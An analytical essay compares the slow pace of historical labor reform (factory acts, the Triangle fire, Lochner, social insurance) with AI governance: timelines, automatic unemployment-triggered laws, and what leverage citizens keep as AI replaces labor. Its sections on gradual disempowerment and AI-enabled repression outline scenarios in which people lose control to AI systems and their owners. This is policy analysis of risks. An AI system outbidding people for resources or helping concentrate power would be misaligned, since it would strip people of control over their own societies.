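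Later starting dates shorten the delays. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) dates America's main industrial transformation from 1860, only 19 years before Massachusetts appointed factory inspectors. American antitrust took 9 years if the count begins with the merger wave of 1895. British social insurance took 58 years instead of 118 if the count begins around 1840, when railways were spreading. The German factory delay would fall to 13 years if the count ended in 1853, when Prussia allowed a few districts to appoint inspectors. A few delays could therefore be as short as 9 to 19 years, but most remain several decades long under any reasonable choice of dates.

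### The Triangle fire

On March 25, 1911, fire broke out at the Triangle Waist Company, which made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-story building in New York. Workers on the ninth floor ran to exits that the company had illegally locked, and the fire department's ladders reached only to the seventh floor. The fire killed 146 people, most of them young women, and crowds in the street watched some of them jump.

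The Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* describes an unusually fast political response. On April 5 more than 100,000 people marched up Fifth Avenue. A new Committee on Safety lobbied the legislature, whose own building had just had a fire. On June 30, 97 days after the disaster, the state created a commission with the power to make witnesses testify under oath. Two powerful legislators, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, led it, so its proposals had support in the legislature.

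The commission's staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. The commission listed 8 resulting laws for 1912, 20 for 1913 and 3 for 1914, in a list reproduced in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020). The laws required fire drills, sprinklers and better exits, and also washrooms, ventilation and limits on women's night work. Experts such as Frances Perkins, later the US secretary of labor, were already studying those problems before the fire led people to listen to them.

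New York had employed factory inspectors since 1886, and the Historical Society of the New York Courts (2023) lists lax enforcement of the building code among the failures that came to light. The state therefore already had a weak law, and the disaster shortened the wait for a strong one.

Other disasters led to less reform. After 23 people died in a mine at Rich Hill, Missouri, the state passed an inspection law in 1889 and a broader one in 1891 that left most inspections to the towns. Few towns carried them out, and Missouri had no proper inspection department until 1901, according to a Department of Labor history. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than twice as many people as the Triangle fire. Congress responded by creating a Bureau of Mines that at first had no power to inspect mines. New York, by contrast, had a commission that worked for years and legislators who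 could pass its bills.

### Statistics and copying

In quieter times, a state statistics bureau could help by proposing laws as well as counting accidents. The Massachusetts labor statistics bureau asked for laws on unguarded machinery in its first annual report, in 1870, and supplied a draft in 1875. The state passed its factory act in 1877. Connecticut, where the head of the equivalent bureau opposed inspection, waited ten more years. Unions also pressed for the Massachusetts law, so the bureau does not deserve all the credit.

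Legislators could also save time by copying. Massachusetts borrowed heavily from the British acts, and other states copied parts of the Massachusetts law word for word. Pennsylvania's labor bureau sent a staff member to Massachusetts to study the law. More than forty years passed between the first American child labor law and the first factory inspectors, but only twenty years after that, fourteen states had factory acts.

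States were less successful at copying each other's laws where legislators feared losing investment. Iowa waited until 1902 to pass its law, and in 1910 the historian E. H. Downey complained that the state had failed to learn from others' mistakes. Although the states' laws were similar, their inspection staffs ranged from more than a hundred people to none, according to the Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance*.

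### Courts and employers

In 1895 New York limited bakers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. A court fined Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner in Utica, for letting an employee work longer. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), by five votes to four. The Court held that the limit interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to agree on hours, and that baking was not unhealthy enough to justify the limit.

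Child labor reform took even longer. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in the products of factories that employed children under 14, or that made those under 16 work more than eight hours a day. Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill, sued to keep them there. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), again by five to four, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use its power over trade to control how factories made their goods. Congress tried a tax instead, which the Court struck down in 1922. Congress then proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. It did not pass a lasting national law until 1938, 22 years after the first.

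State courts also delayed reform. On March 24, 1911, the day before the Triangle fire, New York's highest court struck down a compulsory accident compensation law. It held that the law took employers' property without due process (Lewis, 1911, *The Constitutional Problem of Workmen's Compensation*). According to the law firm Brandon J. Broderick, the fire helped build support for a constitutional amendment and a new law in 1913, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1917. Legal protection for unions took longer. American courts generally let employers make workers promise not to join a union, as Fishback notes, and in 1908 the Supreme Court struck down the 1898 law that protected union members on the railways.

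British judges also weakened labor laws, but Parliament could overrule them with an ordinary act. Parliament responded to the 1850 ruling on relays within months and to the Taff Vale judgment in a little over five years.

The Supreme Court was less consistent than *Lochner* suggests. In 1908 it upheld a limit on women's hours, and in 1917 it upheld a ten-hour law that covered men. Washington State passed a minimum wage for women in 1913 and kept it despite a 1923 ruling against such laws. The Court upheld it in 1937. Even so, an employer in 1910 could reasonably hope that a lawsuit would defeat a new law, and so had good reason not to comply early.

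Employers delayed reform in legislatures as well. In 1886, opponents of factory inspection in Connecticut argued that inspectors would expose trade secrets and discourage employers' voluntary efforts. AI companies now face similar questions about what outside evaluators may publish. In Pennsylvania, a senator held up an inspection bill in committee until the reformer Florence Kelley persuaded a sugar company to pressure him.

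Opponents also tried to undo reforms after they passed. New York's employers called the laws passed after the fire impractical and costly, and in 1915 the legislature passed many of the bills they wanted. The governor vetoed all but one. In Germany, the Nazi government abolished workers' unions in 1933, fifteen years after employers had agreed to bargain with them.

### AI on the same timescale

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The table counts from that date and includes two forecasts from November 2026.

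| Event | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI services take effect, August 2023 | 9 months |
| First bans in the EU's AI Act apply, February 2025 | 2 years, 2 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 2 years, 8 months |
| California's SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 3 years, 1 month |
| EU can fine developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 3 years, 8 months |
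| EU duties for AI in hiring and dismissal, moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | 5 years |
| Patel's forecast: AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | About 7 years |
| Erdil's median forecast: full automation by 2040 | About 17 years |

The first AI laws took much less time than the first factory act, which Parliament passed 31 years after Arkwright opened his mill. The wait for AI laws seems shorter partly because the count starts late. Researchers had already been making rapid progress for about a decade when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU's first duties for general-purpose models came 13 years after 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests.

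The United States still has no national safety rules for frontier developers. Lehane wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that the company wanted Congress to make such rules mandatory.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

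The difference between Erdil's and Patel's timelines matters less for legislators than it seems. American antitrust, the fastest measure in the historical table, took 24 years to reach enforcement. At that speed, the first well-enforced limits on AI companies would arrive in 2046, six years after Erdil's median date for full automation. There would be three or four more American presidential elections before full automation on Erdil's timeline and one on Patel's.

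Postponements also do more harm when the technology is improving faster. The EU delayed its rules on AI used in hiring and dismissal by 16 months. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is that AI is improving twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025. If that is right, those 16 months bring as much progress as 32 months did then.

### Can legislatures keep up?

Amodei thinks policymakers cannot keep up with AI at their present pace. He points out that Congress can take several years to act, while on current trends AI may work like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. He worries that even the newer policy efforts are at least a year behind.

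Amodei also explains that acting early is difficult because a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023, Anthropic thought detailed safety laws might impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so it supported disclosure rules first. That choice was defensible, though it also suited Anthropic, which would have had to obey the stricter rules.

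The usual reply is that new technology changes the economy slowly. Vickers and Ziebarth find that steam added little to British growth before 1830. Factories got the full benefit of electricity only after their owners had reorganized the shop floor. A chart in Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* shows that AI could in theory do far more of people's work than they now use it for. Fortune reports that American job openings still roughly matched the number of unemployed people in June 2026. In Senate testimony, the economist Liya Palagashvili cited two studies that found weaker hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but no broad rise in unemployment.

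This reply is convincing about jobs, at least for the next few years, but weaker on ownership. A law firm may need five years to reorganize around AI, but a developer can sign contracts for most of the available chips long before then. If legislators don't act until AI causes unemployment, they may still be able to help displaced workers, but it may be too late to prevent a few companies from controlling the compute.

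### Laws that start by themselves

A legislature can save time by passing a law now that takes effect when a measurable condition occurs. Vickers and Ziebarth give the example of American disability insurance, which came to support many people as factory jobs disappeared, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. It could grow without a new vote because it was already law.

The pandemic showed the danger of delaying reform. New unemployment claims in the United States jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million a week, more than nine times the previous record, according to NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). By then it was too late for thorough reform, and Congress had to improvise.

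Several proposals now use unemployment as a trigger:

- **Longer benefits.** A Senate bill that Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would allow 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.
- **A general response.** Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill to start an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stays above 5.5 percent for two quarters, as Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*, reports.
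- **A rising tax.** A House bill would tax large AI companies at 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise with it.

The table shows when published figures would have set off the first two triggers in past recessions, assuming that both used the national rate and that one month at 8.5 percent was enough.

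| Trigger | Recession that began in December 2007 | Pandemic shock of March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | January 2009 | October 2020 |
| 8.5% in one month | April 2009 | May 2020 |

The lower threshold would have triggered the law sooner in the slow crisis, and the higher one in the sudden crisis. A law could include both and take effect when either is met. Neither threshold is early, since even the lower one would have been met more than a year into the recession in the slow crisis.

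The unemployment rate can also miss displacement, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose a labor force of 100 people has 4 unemployed, and AI displaces 5 more. If all five look for work, unemployment rises to 9 percent. If four of them stop looking, the rate is 5 out of 96, or 5.2 percent, and neither trigger is met. Benefit claims are no better a signal. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that in 2026 they did not rise when unemployment did.

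The labor share would reflect falling pay that the unemployment rate does not, but it is hard to choose a threshold. Most of the fall in the American labor share since 2000 came before AI had much effect, so any threshold from about 54 to 63 percent would have started the program too early, while a threshold of 50 percent might start it too late. A sliding scale would avoid this problem. For example, a tax on profits could rise by one percentage point for each further point that labor's share falls.

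A trigger based on job losses due to AI would create a different difficulty, because employers and officials would argue over the cause of each layoff. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against repeating Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former program with restrictive eligibility rules. A general trigger avoids those arguments but reacts to every recession, so the House bill would raise taxes on AI companies even if a pandemic had caused the recession. Ignoring the cause is acceptable for benefits, since people need the money whatever the reason, but it is harder to defend for a tax on one industry.

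Automatic laws also need maintenance. The United States has had automatic extensions of unemployment benefits since 1970, but Anthropic notes that they can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly added emergency extensions. One rule prevents a state from starting a new extension within 13 weeks of the last one. A bill summarized by the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2025) would remove that rule. Senators Wyden and Bennet had published a draft of a broader overhaul in 2021 and, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023), introduced a bill in 2023. Wyden was still trying to get an overhaul passed in October 2026.

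A law has little effect if nobody can carry it out. During the pandemic, many states ran their benefit systems on old software and took months to pay emergency extensions. A trigger that relies on such a system would have the same weakness as the Factory Act of 1802, which set rules but provided no inspectors.

Legislators can also change their minds before a trigger takes effect. The EU wrote its rules on hiring and dismissal in advance and set a fixed date for them to take effect, then moved the date less than a month before it arrived. A trigger that starts a benefit would be less vulnerable to such changes than one that starts a tax or a restriction, because companies would have less reason to lobby against it. For a measure that limits owners, the legislature could at least make delay harder by requiring a new vote and a published reason for each postponement.

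## What leverage remains if AI can replace workers

Nineteenth-century mill owners needed workers, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers. The owners of advanced AI may one day need far fewer of all three. Refusing to work, fight or pay taxes would then put little pressure on them, and methods that won concessions in 1889 or 1918 might no longer work. This is probably the most serious objection to using the nineteenth century as a guide to AI.

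### Democracy and the value of labor

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the politics of AI, argues that democracy may be a passing phase. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and most were dictatorships until the past two centuries, when democracy spread alongside industry. Garfinkel explains the timing with ideas from Acemoglu and Robinson. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform became riskier too, since workers lived close together in cities and governments relied on mass armies.

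Automation could reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would gain nothing from educating people they did not employ, and a majority living on welfare would have strong reason to vote for heavy redistribution. Garfinkel concedes that theories of democratization are hard to confirm and that this one neglects culture, but he would still bet against democracy over the coming centuries. If Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are right, the theory would be tested much sooner.

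*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from governments to markets and culture. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also because the systems cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have always had it.

In this account, people lose control through competition, even if no AI system rebels. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. In the milder outcome, people stay well off but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks reasonable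 for the next few years, but the worse outcome requires AI to outperform people at nearly everything, including physical work.

The argument makes separate claims about production, public revenue and coercion, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

### Production without workers

The claim that AI will replace workers in production is still a forecast. Most of the fall in labor's share of American income came before AI had much effect, and few people have lost their jobs to it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so companies still sell mainly to people who live on wages.

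A fall in labor's share of income does not by itself make workers less necessary. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) calculates the labor share at which wages would be highest in a competitive economy, and estimates that the actual share is higher in all twelve industrialized countries it examines. If so, technology that reduced labor's share would raise wages. Because wages in such an economy reflect what one more worker adds to output, owners would also lose more if a worker left, even as they kept a larger share of income. This does not hold if labor's share falls because a few companies gain the power to overcharge.

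Replacement will also be uneven, and the workers AI cannot replace may be able to stop production. Suppose a product passes through ten stages with 100 workers each, and AI takes over nine of the stages. The 100 workers at the remaining stage can still halt all production, and the owner, who has saved nine-tenths of the wage bill, can afford to pay them well. The other 900 have lost their leverage unless those 100 strike on their behalf, as the stevedores did for the London dockers.

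This protection could last for years in jobs such as repairing power lines. It disappears when machines can do the remaining jobs too, because the cost of using a machine then limits every worker's wages.

### Public revenue and the oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare future AI economies with states that depend on oil revenue. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools and keep people productive, while one that sells oil can neglect its citizens and still pay its army. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that scholars of the Middle East summarized this as "no representation without taxation". Drago and Laine expect AI profits to have a stronger version of the same effect, because AI keeps improving while oil runs out.

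One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia. But this measure can be misleading. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is rich and democratic and the Congo is among the world's five poorest countries.

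Norway invests its oil money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy it, because Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is better news for the United States and Europe than for countries that would have to build such institutions during the transition.

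Dictatorships with oil differ widely too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Omanis got hospitals even though they could not choose their ruler, and the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt.

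Researchers still dispute whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil democratized at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratized more than twice as often, and five times as often when only larger producers were counted as oil states.

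Smith and Waldner think the link between oil and dictatorship is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of the small states there might not have survived as separate countries without oil, which biases the comparison, and the link disappears once they correct for this. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that in Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it. Oil money seems to have helped some existing dictators stay in power, but there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies, so Drago and Laine's comparison is more convincing as a warning about autocracies than about established democracies.

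Until the 1970s, foreign oil companies kept most of the profits from oil. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on it, and Andersen and Ross think this is why oil began to help dictators stay in power. AI profits today mostly go to companies, so most governments are closer to the position of the governments of oil-producing countries in 1960 than in 1980.

For a country without large AI companies, the immediate danger is losing tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models automation in the European Union as raising output but shifting income from wages to capital, which most member states tax more lightly. The loss grows if foreigners own the new capital, since their income can leave the country untaxed. The model assumes everyone keeps a job, so it probably understates the problem. As its payroll tax base shrank, a government would depend more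 on its remaining taxpayers but have less money to help them and less power over foreign developers.

### AI and repression

The best evidence concerns coercion and comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it after unrest, so the places with the most unrest also had the most cameras, which made it hard to tell whether the technology worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather conditions that reliably make protests more likely and that police cannot control. The same weather produced less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

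AI that local governments had bought for other purposes had no such effect, so the result is not just due to some places being richer or more modern. Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and moved toward skilled desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study covers one technology in one country, and police officers still had to make the arrests.

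*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how mass surveillance has come to require far less money and labor, and notes that police departments in the United States use predictive systems too. According to the paper, AI extends the reach of rulers who already want authoritarian rule but does not create such rule.

Replacing soldiers would be a much larger change than replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that recruits its army from the population cannot treat people too badly, and that soldiers can refuse orders. The German elite gave up control in 1918 when its army collapsed. An army of autonomous weapons would not collapse that way, although it would still need people to supply and repair it. The weapons could spread to rebels, which would make repression harder.

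Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt drove democratization, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger to a government, and the review deliberately concentrates on transitions led by rulers. Aidt and Franck's study of the 1831 election is better evidence for Britain. Von Knebel gives more weight to governments' need for mass armies and educated workers. Automation could weaken both needs, so the doubt about revolts does little to improve the outlook.

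### When repression becomes cheap

In the simple concession model, an elite concedes only if conceding costs less than repression and less than the expected loss from a revolt. The table uses invented figures, all as percentages of the elite's income. In the last column, the elite is four times richer, but concession and repression each cost as much money as before.

| | Before AI | Cheap AI repression | Cheap AI repression, richer elite |
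|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from revolt | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cost of concession | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Cost of repression | 14 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Cheapest choice | Concede | Repress | Repress |

Even if AI creates so much wealth that its owners can easily afford to share it, they may not do so, because wealth also makes repression more affordable, as the last column shows. But suppose the elite dislikes violence and would give up 2 percent of its income to avoid it. In the middle column, repression then costs the equivalent of 7 percent of income, still less than the 12 percent that concession costs. In the last column, repression costs the equivalent of 3.25 percent and concession costs 3 percent, so even this mild dislike of violence is enough to make concession the better choice.

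As an elite gets richer, a fixed payment takes up a smaller share of its income, but granting the vote remains costly because voters can tax a share of whatever the elite earns. The model therefore predicts that a secure elite is more likely to hand out income than share power, which is roughly what happened in Oman.

In the model, the elite is also a single group that owns the economy and commands the police. In democracies, the owners of AI companies do not command the police, and elected governments can act against them.

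### Votes that people already have

British factory workers in 1830 had to win the vote from people who could refuse it. Adults in today's democracies already have it, so an elite that wanted to silence them would have to take it away. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point in reply to fears of an AI oligarchy. The income from automation has to go to someone, and people will still be able to elect governments that regulate AI and redistribute the gains.

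Parliaments limited factory hours, ended the Lords' veto over budgets and raised top tax rates above 60 percent. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) therefore goes too far in calling it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain the technology companies. It argues that democracy has always coexisted with great inequality of wealth and influence. But it took a world war to raise taxes that high, so the right to vote does not guarantee that people will use it against concentrated wealth.

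Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe how the right could also lose its value. Inequality gives the rich more political influence, which weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. Von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown. Economic development makes this decline less likely to begin but does not help stop it once it has begun.

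Institutions can nevertheless survive long after the conditions that produced them. Britain's landowners kept their veto in the House of Lords until 1911, by which time industry had dominated the economy for generations. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that institutions have this inertia but argue that incentives eventually overcome it. Because bronze was scarce, only a small class of warriors could carry bronze weapons, and that class ruled. Cheap iron armed whole armies, and power spread. These changes took centuries, so they are a poor guide to how long a modern constitution could hold out. Even if it held out for only a few decades, voters would have time to write rules while AI companies still depend on other people.

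### What AI developers still need

| Need | Who could withhold it | Cost of withholding it | Effect of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments and a few suppliers | Lost sales, foreign retaliation | Weakens it slowly; new factories take years |
| Electricity | Utilities and regulators | Lost investment | May increase it as demand grows |
| Sites | Local voters and councils | Lost taxes and construction work | Little |
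| Skilled staff | The staff | Lost pay and shares | Weakens it quickly |
| Customers | Businesses and consumers | A worse or dearer service | Weakens it if developers take over customers' work |
| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | Lost returns | Weakens it once profits cover spending |
| Legal protection | Legislatures and courts | Possibly less investment | Little while governments control force |

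Chinese developers have used overseas data centers to rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

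If Moonshot is right, a government can slow a capable developer considerably without touching its researchers or software. But the rule targets foreign competitors. Washington would find it harder to restrict American developers' access to chips, because it sees their success as a national interest. A developer cut off from new chips would also keep the ones it already has.

Local voters have been willing to act against companies in their own country over data center sites and electricity. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) reports that all but one of those decisions through November 13 limited development. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures forced a December vote on up to $50 billion in bonds for a data center's equipment. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the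 opposition to anger over electricity bills and pollution.

A single town has little leverage because the company can go to the next one, but many towns together have more. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that after the November elections, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Such bans can delay new data centers, but existing ones keep running. Companies can also build abroad or generate their own electricity. A town that objects to noise and high bills may settle for a quieter building and a discount, which would not change who controls the models.

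In 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that they could reverse a board decision by threatening to leave. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought training should stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

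Worried employees at AI companies have leverage only if they are prepared to refuse work, and those who quit might end up doing the same research for a competitor. Refusing will also give them less leverage as AI does more of the research. Some have turned to politics instead. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that employees of AI companies are among the donors to campaign groups that want stricter rules.

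While several AI developers offer similar models, customers have leverage over each developer because they can easily switch to another. They have little leverage over the industry, since they usually stay within it when they switch. Drago and Laine expect developers to start doing their customers' work themselves. A developer that can run a law firm with its own model no longer needs to sell that model to lawyers, although it still needs clients who can pay.

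Investors have more influence while developers are spending heavily on data centers and have not yet earned the money back. A pension fund could demand safety commitments before it invested. Its members would first have to persuade the fund's managers, and other investors might supply the money without conditions. Once a developer can pay for expansion out of profits, it no longer needs investors' money.

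AI developers need courts to enforce contracts, protect trade secrets and stop people from stealing their models. They also need permission to operate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Even with better models, a company would still need legal protection unless it could defend its data centers by itself or the government came to depend on it too heavily to enforce the law against it.

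### Governments' leverage and people's leverage

Governments control legal protection, and AI progress does little to weaken that leverage as long as they also control force. They can also restrict advanced chips, although AI progress may slowly weaken their control over them. Ordinary people can directly withhold sites, their labor and their business as customers. Of these three, withholding sites is the leverage that depends least on what AI can do.

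A government can use its leverage over AI companies for purposes its citizens would not choose. It could offer a developer plenty of chips and light regulation in return for surveillance tools, or let it keep its monopoly in return for a share of the profits. Power over AI companies would then move from their owners to officials, and ordinary people would be no better off. Ordinary people benefit from a government's leverage only to the extent that elections hold officials accountable for how they use it.

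### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress after AI companies and their opponents spent on the campaign through super PACs, which can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, of which $27.9 million came from the side that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million from the sides that wanted stricter rules or campaigned against the industry's power.

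The main industry group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together with Anna Brockman. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs changed their tactics after a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) identifies that state's Senate race as the group's largest bet.

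On the other side, two groups attacked candidates for their ties to the industry, and all their targets lost. Gage counts eleven, though one candidate was on both lists. Most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the wider swing. Results for another network, Public First, support the warning. It backed candidates of both parties who favored safety rules, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost.

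The election results are weak evidence that campaigning against AI wins elections. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since a voter may care about an issue without switching parties over it. It is safer to conclude that more than $100 million in initial funding did not buy the industry a friendly Congress.

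The campaign also divides the AI industry, so it is not a contest between the industry and ordinary people. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, and Amodei and some of the company's researchers gave to its super PACs. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the spending as a reflection of divisions within the industry. Tory landowners once voted for the factory acts partly to hurt the manufacturers, and workers benefited. A split among AI companies could help voters in the same way, but it would help them less on questions where the companies agree, such as a tax on all of them.

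Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing, and perhaps approval, of the most powerful models. On the morning after the election, the Democrats appeared to be heading for as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and then President Trump's signature.
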